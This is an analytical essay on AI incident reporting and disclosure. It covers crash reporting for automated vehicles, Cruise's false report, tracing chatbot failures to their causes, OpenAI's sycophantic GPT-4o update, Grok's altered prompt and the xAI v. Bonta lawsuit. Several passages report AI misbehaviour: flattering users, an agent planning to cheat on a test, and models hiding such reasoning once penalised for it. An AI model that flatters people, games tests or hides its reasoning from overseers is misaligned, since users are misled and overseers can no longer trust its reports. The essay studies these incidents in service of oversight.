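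Some people harmed by an AI system can't know it. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model, in a country where English isn't the main language, that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only their own refusal, and the pattern is visible only in the lender's data. The lender may replace the model years later without anyone having noticed the problem. Sidhu and colleagues note that providers and deployers may also be unable to detect such diffuse harms, so detection depends entirely on the people affected.

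Even harms that do get recorded can take a long time to enter a database. For the incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and when it was entered, the median gap was 117 days. In a quarter of these cases it was more than 485 days, during which a developer could release several new models.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure the shortfall for one very serious harm. They asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm when American users sought support. Once they had removed duplicates and trend pieces, the OECD monitor contained one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025. To estimate the true number of such conversations, they combined several public figures:

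- The number of Americans using chatbots each week, which they put at about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
- The share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. OpenAI had published a figure of around 0.15% for ChatGPT.
- The share of poor responses in OpenAI's own tests, which fell from about 60% in 2024 to about 8% in late 2025 as the company released better models.

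For one week in December 2025, this gives about 365,000 conversations (243 million × 0.15%), with poor responses in about 29,000 of them. The estimated number of poor responses was 2.4 million for 2024 and 4 million for 2025.

These numbers are rough. The researchers applied ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot, and OpenAI tested its models on deliberately difficult conversations, so the real share of poor responses was probably lower. The numbers being compared also measure different things, since the database entries concern deaths and injuries, and most poor responses presumably led to neither. Still, an overseer who had only the database would not know the problem was this large. The best evidence was a percentage that OpenAI chose to publish and that no incident law would have required. For harms this private, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the platforms.

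Their study also found that counting incidents is a problem because entries differ greatly in scale. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, most of them about one person or one safety test. Two were about statements or assessments that covered large numbers of people or chatbots. The harm in all 12 totaled between about 10,000 and 110,000, nearly all of it from those two. Sidhu and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a fault that recurs, or affects many people through one model, is one incident or many.

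### Forty reports against ten

Suppose Northmere receives 40 reports of dangerous medical advice in a year and a smaller rival, Calder, receives 10. If people had 2 billion conversations with Northmere's model that year and 100 million with Calder's, Calder's record is five times worse per conversation, even though Northmere received four times as many reports.

Now suppose that Calder phones a sample of its customers and has a prominent complaint button, so it learns of half its incidents, while Northmere waits for letters and learns of 2%. Dividing each company's number of reports by the share of incidents it detects gives an estimate of the true number.

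| | Northmere | Calder |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 10 |
| Conversations | 2 billion | 100 million |
| Reports per billion conversations | 20 | 100 |
| Share of incidents detected | 2% | 50% |
| Estimated incidents | 2,000 | 20 |
| Estimated incidents per billion conversations | 1,000 | 200 |

Northmere is now five times worse than Calder. With these report counts, the ranking reverses whenever Calder's detection rate is more than five times Northmere's. A regulator who published a ranking based on the third row would penalise Calder for looking for harm.

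The choice of denominator also matters, because most people don't ask a chatbot about medicines. If 1% of Northmere's conversations and 20% of Calder's concerned medicines, each company would have had 20 million relevant conversations. Comparing 40 reports directly with 10 would then have been fair if both companies detected the same share of incidents.

An outsider usually has only the first row. Companies rarely publish how much people use each product for each purpose, and the detection rate is unknown almost by definition, because it depends on how many incidents nobody found. Comparing one company with itself over time is somewhat safer, because the error cancels out if its detection rate stays the same.

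### Crash reports for automated driving

Road vehicles are the best test of what incident disclosure can achieve, because the United States has made reports compulsory and public. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named companies, currently 106, to report certain crashes. The order covers driverless systems and driver assistance that controls steering and speed but needs an attentive driver.

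A company must report a crash if the system was running at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, inflated an air bag, or involved the vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For driverless vehicles, the order also covers crashes that require a tow truck and many that damage only property. The company must report serious crashes within five days of hearing about them from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified them. NHTSA estimates in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it will receive about 9,600 reports and updates a year and that each takes about two hours to prepare.

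NHTSA publishes the reports every month in files that anyone can download. They list the company, vehicle model, month, road conditions, what the vehicle hit and a description of events. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company can ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the description. Readers may therefore know that a crash took place but not what happened or which software was in use.

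#### The missing miles

Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA warns that its incident figures aren't adjusted for either, so readers can't use them to compare Waymo with a company that runs 30 cars.

The order produced 537 reports of driverless crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues used an industry association's figures and Waymo's public announcements to estimate that driverless vehicles covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. On that basis, the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. They had to extrapolate the 2025 mileage, but it would have to be wrong by more than 40% for the rate to have risen. A June 2025 rule change that excused companies from reporting certain minor crashes may account for some of the fall.

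The reports also have Calder's problem. Driverless vehicles record and transmit a lot of data, so their operators generally learn of a crash quickly. Many cars with driver assistance are privately owned and send back little data, so the manufacturer may never hear of a crash unless the owner reports it and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA acknowledges that a manufacturer may report more crashes just because it has better data connections.

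Several commenters on the order asked for more information in 2026, but NHTSA declined to add mileage. The agency describes the order as an early-warning mechanism that isn't meant to produce "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That is reasonable for an agency that can demand data, but it doesn't help a city deciding which driverless taxi company to admit.

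#### What Cruise left out

A compulsory report can still be misleading. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video, but because of a technical fault, NHTSA didn't see the part with the dragging. The written report Cruise filed that afternoon also left out the dragging, although it had to describe events before, during and after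 the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but didn't correct the written report, even when it filed a second one ten days after the crash.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and accept three years of conditions, including a safety compliance programme and yearly reports to prosecutors.

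Cruise's report left out the most important fact for anyone looking for a fault in the software, which was that the taxi dragged the woman. The taxi could hardly have avoided her when she was thrown in front of it, but it then failed to detect that she was under its wheels and started moving again. No one could have learned this from the public files alone. The omission came to light because there was a video that the agency could compare with Cruise's report.

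#### The 2025 changes and the order today

NHTSA amended the order in April 2025, effective 16 June. It extended the shortest reporting deadline from one day to five and shortened the form. Two companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information, which should make the totals more accurate. For driverless vehicles, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some collisions with less than $1,000 of damage, mainly those in which another vehicle hit the driverless one.

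The change to the driver-assistance rules drew the most criticism. Manufacturers no longer have to report a crash just because the car needed towing. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation that tests cars, welcomed the programme's survival but objected that NHTSA had reduced the requirements instead of addressing under-reporting. The objection seems fair, because manufacturers already know least about crashes in these cars, and a crash that leaves a car needing a tow is not trivial, even if nobody is hurt and the air bags do not deploy.

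In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged and said it plans to make it a permanent regulation. It also declined to require independent verification of the reports. It reasoned that companies should report while the evidence is fresh, and that its staff can check the reports against police records, news stories and public complaints.

NHTSA refused to add near misses to its crash-reporting order because of the extra work for companies. The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so it doesn't require a company to report that its robotaxi drove past a stopped school bus while children were crossing, unless the robotaxi hit one of them.

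## Can an incident be explained without knowing how the system was built?

A report that a robotaxi passed a stopped school bus establishes what the car did. To predict whether the car will do it again, an engineer has to find out if the software failed to recognise the bus, misread its stop sign or followed a faulty rule about overtaking. Engineers face the same problem with chatbot failures, and chatbot companies hold most of the evidence.

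### Six possible causes of one wrong answer

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan's *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* treats an incident as the result of a chain of causes. Some come from how a developer trained the model or set it up, and others from the circumstances of a particular use, such as an ambiguous request or a tool that stopped working. At least six causes could explain why Tilly, the pharmacy chain's chatbot, told a customer she could take a painkiller with her blood thinner.

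| Possible cause | What might have happened | Records an investigator needs | Who has them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Forum posts wrongly called the combination safe | The dataset and the filters | Northmere |
| Training objective | Raters rewarded short, confident answers | Instructions to raters, the ratings, copies of the model from before and after | Northmere |
| Standing instructions | The chain discouraged referrals to the counter | Dated text of the instructions | Pharmacy chain |
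| Safeguards | A filter for dangerous advice was off or missed the answer | Filter settings and logs | Either company |
| Deployer's set-up | Tilly tried to look up the chain's leaflet and failed | Log of each lookup and its result | Pharmacy chain |
| User | She misspelled the name of her medicine | The whole conversation | Pharmacy chain |

Tilly's answer alone fits nearly all of these. An investigator could narrow them down by replaying the conversation and changing one thing at a time. Chatbots don't always give the same answer to the same question, so each version needs many replays. Suppose Tilly gives the dangerous answer in 40 of 100 replays under the original conditions, in 38 after the pharmacy chain deletes the line about the counter, and in 5 when Northmere substitutes a copy of the model from before its raters started work. The later training would be the most likely cause, and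 the insurer's chatbot that runs on the same model would probably make the same mistake. The chain could run the first two tests itself, but only Northmere has the older copy needed for the third.

AI agents need more detailed logs because they take actions as well as answer questions. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), an incident may come from a faulty tool, the wrong tool, the wrong inputs or the wrong order of steps. The log should also include the identity the agent used for each action. Without that, an investigator can't tell whether an agent that deleted a file had been wrongly given permission or had bypassed the access controls.

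An agent's written reasoning can be useful evidence too. Ezell and colleagues mention one agent whose reasoning included its plan to cheat on a test. But they cite a finding that penalising a model for such reasoning can lead it to hide the behaviour. An investigator therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model before trusting the logged reasoning.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

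On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to reduce the effect and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

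OpenAI explained the problem after fixing it. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called the company's initial post "relatively thin" but compared the fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good postmortem of a service outage. According to OpenAI, several reward signals score the model's answers during its later training, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

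This can happen without anybody choosing flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while user ratings give them 4 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the score and user ratings for 10%, the honest answer wins 7.6 to 5.4. If each counts for half, the flattering answer wins 7 to 6.

OpenAI also explained why it had missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but no test before release measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches.

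People outside OpenAI could confirm the flattery by using ChatGPT that weekend, but they could not confirm its cause, because the post includes neither the weights of the reward signals nor the feedback data. OpenAI itself called its explanation an "early assessment".

### What later research adds

Outsiders can test whether a suspected cause produces sycophancy in other models. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested three of them at Meta. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt.

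The first suspected cause was human ratings. In three public datasets of people's choices between answers, the preferred answers were only slightly more agreeable on average, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. The effect varied a good deal by dataset. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, raters in one dataset clearly favoured agreeable answers, while those in another slightly favoured less agreeable ones. Automated judges instructed to reward qualities such as empathy raised inappropriate agreement by only about 3 percentage points in one small model. The largest effect came from placing a profile of the user directly before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

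These results make OpenAI's account less obvious than it sounds. OpenAI had said it had no evidence that ChatGPT's memory of its users broadly increased sycophancy, but remembered details are rather like the profiles that had the largest effect in Meta's tests. The results don't refute the account, because OpenAI blamed its own users' thumbs ratings in combination with other changes, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied different data.

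A fully open model allows a much better investigation. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo 3, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during a single stage of training, which taught the model with pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

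The data for that stage had no obvious examples of the behaviour. Only 11 conversations, or 0.004% of the data, involved a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't give in wrongly in any of them. Most of the effect came from pairs in which a large model had written every preferred answer and a small one every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to a user. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that training favoured the small model's answers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

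An overseer could have read all roughly 260,000 pairs without finding the fault. To explain it, Blank and colleagues had to know which models had written the answers and be able to repeat the training. The EU's form requires developers to name models that generated their synthetic data but has no entry for which model's answers the training favoured.

### Grok and South Africa

On 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours because the replies were public. The Star's *Why was Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with South Africa* (2025) reports that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and received an answer about white farmers.

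Researchers came quite close to the cause from the replies alone. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta argued that somebody had probably changed the system prompt. He said a subtler change to the model's weights would have taken much longer and would have affected only relevant questions. Golbeck noticed that the replies made nearly identical points, which suggested an explicit instruction. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech considered the system prompt a likely cause but thought there were other possibilities. A further round of training could have been faulty, or someone could have deliberately amplified the topic inside the model, as Anthropic had once done with the Golden Gate Bridge as a demonstration.

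xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and then confirmed the leading theory. Somebody had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that xAI didn't say who. By then somebody had also deleted many of the replies. Grok itself had offered a social scientist what it presented as the new text, but chatbots often make things up, so its account was poor evidence.

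The new instruction explains the replies, but not how somebody was able to add it. xAI said the person had got around its review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Three months earlier, the company had blamed an employee for a prompt change that stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Outsiders had no way to check either of xAI's accounts.

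As a remedy, xAI promised stricter reviews, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. In July 2025, after xAI had begun publishing the prompts, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed outdated code that had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. The company also quoted an instruction telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this instruction didn't appear in the published prompt history, and that xAI updated the collection by hand.

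The public could read the prompts xAI had uploaded but couldn't be sure Grok was using them. Still, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI was publishing its prompts regularly, while Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed none for their most advanced systems.

### How much documentation exists for systems in incidents

Companies publicly explain few incidents, so investigators often have to start from existing documentation. In *AI Data Transparency*, Worth, Snaith and colleagues (2024) tested how much this documentation would help them. Most of the team worked at the Open Data Institute, a research organisation in London.

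The researchers started with the 642 incidents in the AI Incident Database in early March 2024. They kept the 135 that had happened since January 2022 and whose reports mentioned "data". They then removed 46 duplicate systems, 23 cases that didn't identify a system clearly enough, 10 in which the AI system wasn't clearly at fault and 2 that weren't in English. That left 54 systems.

For 29 of the 54, they couldn't find out which model was involved, so they couldn't look for its data. These included all seven self-driving systems, all five facial recognition systems and five of the six recommendation systems. The 25 they could identify were mostly chatbots and image generators, whose makers tend to name their models.

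They searched public documents on those 25 systems for ten kinds of information about data, a list taken from the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The list covers the data's size, sources and creators; how the developer selected, curated and augmented it; whether harmful material was filtered out; and the data's copyright status, licences and personal information. The documents covered two of the ten for the average system, and none for nine of the systems. No developer disclosed its data licences, and only Adobe addressed whether its data was under copyright.

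One researcher did the sampling and scoring, and the team didn't contact the companies, so it may have missed some documents. But it gave a point for any significant information, even if incomplete. The study also didn't test whether better documentation would have explained any of the 54 cases. Since then, EU law has led to many more training data summaries, but mostly for general-purpose models. Such a summary wouldn't help anyone investigate a facial recognition system whose maker hasn't disclosed which model it uses.

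### Tracing an answer to its training data

If an investigator does have the training data, software can search it for the origin of an answer. The most practical tool is probably OLMoTrace, which looks for passages of an answer that appear word for word in the OLMo models' training data, a collection of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool uses an alphabetical index of all that text, so it doesn't have to read the whole collection each time (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows the documents they came from, usually within five seconds.

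If Tilly's answer repeated a sentence from a health forum, a tool like this could find the post. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't mean the document caused the answer. The same sentence could appear in the data even if the cause was the raters' preference for confident answers. The search also requires the complete training data, which the public doesn't have for nearly every commercial model.

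Other methods try to estimate cause directly. Influence functions use the model's internal calculations to estimate how its output would have changed if a particular training example had counted for more or less. According to Liu and colleagues, they are too expensive to run on trillions of tokens. Researchers have been looking for cheaper routes:

- Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, work backwards. They nudge the finished model towards and away from an answer, then check which training texts it predicts better or worse as a result. They still call the general problem "a fundamental open problem".
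- Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026), in *Concept Influence*, trace a general pattern inside the model, rather than a single answer, back to the data. Their method performs about as well as influence functions at a much lower cost.

But the estimates can be wrong. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which they only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested the methods on a planted behaviour. He rewarded a small model for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", so he knew which training examples were responsible. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without those examples weakened the behaviour in all three runs, while removing an equal number of others changed nothing. The tracing methods were much less dependable, because their estimates for individual examples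 changed from run to run, and even when the same model generated a new set of answers. He tested only one small model, but if the methods are unreliable for a planted cause, they will probably do no better with the scattered cause of sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found, where removing up to 60,000 examples picked out by a tracing method barely reduced the behaviour.

Disagreement between methods could also cause trouble in court. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. Northmere might choose one whose results implicate a data supplier. Retraining the model without the suspect data would provide far better evidence, but it requires the data, the training code and a great deal of computing power, so in practice only Northmere could do it.

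### Preserving the evidence

An investigator can run these tests only if the evidence still exists. Developers replace models often, and somebody deleted many of Grok's replies within hours. GovAI therefore wants the law to specify what data frontier developers must keep. For agents, Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and deployers keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools, and give investigators access on request. In Tilly's case, the most useful records would be the exact version of the model, that day's standing instructions and the log of the conversation. However, many conversations contain medical details that customers would rather see deleted.

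GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which EU law doesn't currently require. OpenAI and xAI each explained their own failures and decided what to leave out. Voluntary investigations of recent events, including the Hugging Face breach, identified concrete lessons, but GovAI found their scope too limited to settle important questions. For example, Arnold and Llerena note that outsiders couldn't determine what prompts and incentives the models had in that breach, or how hard the test environment was to escape. They argue that authorities often won't know which details matter until after an event, so a reporting form can't replace the power to investigate.

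CSET had earlier proposed a permanent agency to look for root causes and recommend safety measures. Under GovAI's proposal, developers would also have to plan a fix after the investigation, someone would check that they had carried it out, and other companies would learn the lessons.

### Fixing a fault without explaining it

Authorities can order a fix before anyone knows the cause, and waiting for an explanation can do harm. OpenAI began restoring the old version of GPT-4o four days before it published a fuller explanation.

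Courts can also award damages without a technical explanation. Under strict liability, a victim typically has to show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the company was careless. If a court accepted that a chatbot is defective when it recommends a dangerous combination of medicines, she wouldn't have to prove whether the forum posts or the raters caused the fault. This is a considerable advantage for someone who could never afford to examine Northmere's data. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to find the cause itself, since it will have to pay again if the fault injures someone else.

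But a remedy that ignores the cause is likely to be too broad or too narrow. The pharmacy chain's remedy, blocking every question about combining medicines, also blocks the ones Tilly answers correctly, and it leaves the insurer's chatbot unchanged. OpenAI was able to go back to an earlier version because that version had behaved better, but a company whose earlier models all share a fault can't fix it that way. If a court orders the pharmacy chain to pay, the chain may sue Northmere, and the two companies will then argue about the cause anyway.

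A note from the AI Incident Database suggests that product liability for software could also make it harder for companies to collect records of incidents, because victims can use the records that help engineers find a fault as proof of it.

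## Who should be allowed to see each kind of disclosure?

How much a company is willing to disclose depends partly on who will read it, so the choice of audience affects what a disclosure contains as well as who benefits from it. Northmere, for example, might tell the EU's AI Office that its raters rewarded confident answers but refuse to say so on its website.

There are four main audiences:

- The public, including customers, authors, journalists and people whom an AI system has harmed. They can switch products, complain or sue, but nobody can take information back once it is public.
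- Regulators, who can demand more detail and order changes. They may lack the staff to read what they receive.
- Vetted outside assessors, such as auditors and research groups, who see confidential material on condition that they don't pass it on. They can check a company's claims without giving away its secrets, but everyone else has to trust them.
- Other developers, who could avoid repeating Northmere's mistakes but could also copy whatever makes its model good.

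### What different groups want to know

Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026: 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 builders (who develop models or products based on them) and 56 policymakers (who work or advise on AI regulation). Respondents rated the importance of 13 kinds of information, such as sources for an answer, training data and independent audits, and said whether each was available in an AI tool they used. The researchers also held a focus group with 20 of the users.

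All three groups wanted much the same things, above all accurate answers and protection of their privacy. They differed in how much of the information they could find.

| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance of the 13 kinds of information (0–100) | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average share who said it was available | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Said current practices meet their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
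| Knew of or had used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

System cards are developers' descriptions of a system, its tests and its limitations. They are public, but most users have never heard of them. Privacy policies are public too, yet only 66% of users said that privacy information was available, compared with 80% of builders, probably because builders know better where to look.

The survey measured what people believed was available, not what companies had published. The calculation for training data excluded the 112 respondents who couldn't say either way. The researchers recruited the policymakers mainly through personal contacts. None of the 13 items was a record of past incidents, so the survey can't show whether people want incident reports as much as information about training.

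The information people wanted also depended on what they were doing. Respondents picked the three most useful kinds of information in different scenarios. When the question was trivial, 12% of users chose the limits on what a system should be used for, but 44% did when it was about health. The woman who asked Tilly about her painkiller would probably have found a warning about drug interactions more useful than a list of datasets.

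When builders had to choose between models, 77% picked at least one item from a group that included training data, audits and benchmarks, compared with 56% in the trivial scenario. The pharmacy chain faced this kind of choice when it picked Northmere. Most customers would benefit from development disclosure only indirectly, through businesses, journalists or researchers who read it.

### xAI's case against California

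The main legal test of public development disclosure is *xAI v. Bonta*. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI sued Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law, AB 2013, took effect. The next day, it posted a short summary of its training data that it said revealed no trade secrets. In January it asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction to suspend enforcement while the case continued.

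xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three claims:

- Taking of property. The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without compensation. xAI says that information about its datasets is a trade secret and that California would destroy its value by making the company publish it.
- Compelled speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. xAI says that AB 2013 violates it by dictating what developers must publish.
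- Vagueness. xAI says the law doesn't make clear which systems and datasets it covers or how much detail it requires, so a developer has to disclose too much to be safe.

xAI's commercial argument is that a model trained on sources its rivals lack can respond in ways theirs can't. The company calls the law a "roadmap" for competitors, who have the skill to use the information. Consumers, it says, care far more about how a model performs.

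Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified any of its own. The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

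He was also not persuaded by the claim that the law was vague. xAI objected that the law doesn't define "dataset", but used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint. "High-level summary" might be unclear by itself, but the law follows it with a list of topics. He left some questions open for lack of evidence, including whether "training" data and "development" data are the same thing.

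The claim about compelled speech was harder to dismiss. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that American courts use three standards for such laws, and that the choice often decides the case:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what somebody must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
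- Intermediate scrutiny, or the *Central Hudson* test, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, and most laws that qualify for it survive.

Bernal decided that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech because it gives people information for comparing AI models on the market. His example was a consumer who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on certain medical data. He seemed inclined to think the law would pass the *Zauderer* test, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning under that standard but not a likelihood, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's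 *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

Each side's position is awkward to defend. California says the law requires only high-level descriptions, which makes it hard to see what secrets a developer would lose. But very general descriptions may not help consumers enough to justify the law, and Bernal expressly left xAI room to prove that. xAI has to argue that the information is valuable to rivals but nearly worthless to customers. Both could be true, since an engineer at a rival company can do more with a list of datasets than a customer can. The survey by Smith and colleagues partly supports xAI, because users preferred sources, explanations and confidence scores, but training data was also among the largest unmet needs in all three groups.

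#### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It argued that the only interest California had asserted was "consumer curiosity", and that the judge had merely speculated that the state might come up with a better one, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). Bonta answered in July that helping consumers choose between models "is classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports.

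Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit writing with 28 scholars and civil society groups, was one of several groups that filed briefs supporting California. It compares the law to a requirement for ingredient labels. xAI argues that the disclosures can't be commercial speech because it has no economic reason to make them. The non-profit replies that drug makers have no economic reason to list side effects either. It adds that xAI itself compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing, when it argued that the data were secret.

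The comparison with food labels is helpful, but it makes the disclosure laws look slightly more demanding than they are. Food makers have to list ingredients in order of weight, while the EU's form doesn't require developers to disclose the mix of training data at all. Food makers also don't have to publish their recipes, and xAI's claim would be much stronger against a law that required AI developers to disclose the equivalent.

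xAI's best precedent is probably *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law about social media in 2024. Companies would have had to report how they moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation, which meant taking positions on disputed subjects. xAI compares this with having to explain the purpose of its datasets and of any cleaning. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology considers such explanations plain product information. That seems right for a statement such as "we removed duplicates", but less clearly so if a developer has to explain why it removed some political websites.

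Two other briefs stress what the public could learn. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) asks for a relaxed standard of review and argues that people need the information as citizens as well as consumers. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) joined an international association for safe AI and several researchers in warning that undisclosed data can contain personal information, illegal material and test questions.

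The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI found no published decision as of 28 November, though CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) predicts one this year. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so xAI can still gather evidence and go to trial if it loses.

The court's reasons could matter more than the result. Sokhansanj (2026) warns in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that xAI's theory would also threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and ordinary disclosure rules in finance and health. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts about their products, not for judgments on contested issues. By that reasoning, a requirement to list data sources is easier to defend than a requirement to assess a dataset's bias.

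The same court recently ruled in roughly the same way on climate reporting. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that California can make companies disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but for now can't make them report indirect emissions or financial risks from climate change. A company can measure its own emissions fairly directly, but has to rely largely on judgment to estimate its climate risk.

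The audience also matters under the First Amendment. Bernal treated AB 2013 as a requirement to speak directly to the public, which normally triggers strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He distinguished this from a duty to report to the government. Incident laws that send reports to officials may therefore be easier to defend than laws that make companies publish them.

### What rivals and misusers could learn

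OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without suing. Sokhansanj argues that if California accepts such general documents, xAI will have to show why its own summary would reveal more than theirs did. This is a good reply to the trade secret objection, but only for broad summaries, which Shen and colleagues found too vague to protect privacy or copyright.

More detailed disclosures raise a more serious problem because they could help a company's rivals. Rivals could easily guess that Northmere used a web crawl and medical reference books, but they would learn much more from its exact mix of sources, its filtering rules and the instructions it gave to raters. An investigator of Tilly's answer would also need these records, so there is a strong case for giving them to a regulator or an assessor instead of publishing them.

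A membership query largely avoids this conflict. If Northmere tells the illustrator whether it used her drawings of wrens, she gets the fact she needs and a rival learns almost nothing. A rival might reconstruct the dataset by submitting millions of queries, but Northmere could limit the service to people asking about their own work.

Developers also defend secrecy on grounds of safety, which can be reasonable, as the abuse images in LAION-5B showed. The same concern applies to disclosing incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* distinguishes security incidents, in which outsiders compromise a system, from safety incidents, in which the system harms outsiders. Publishing a security weakness can help attackers, but others can learn from a safety hazard only if they are told about it.

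Northmere would have good reason to withhold the exact wording that gets dangerous requests past its filter. It would have much less reason to hide that Tilly missed the interaction between a painkiller and a blood thinner, because pharmacists and patients could use that information straight away.

Software companies often keep a weakness secret until they have fixed it. But an AI model's faults are probabilistic and harder to fix, so a rule that allowed secrecy until they were fixed might allow it forever. Requiring disclosure by a set deadline would be safer.

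### Which incident reports stay secret

Under the incident laws in California, New York and the EU, only officials routinely see individual reports. The two states will publish anonymised summaries each year, and Sokhansanj notes that California's must also omit trade secrets.

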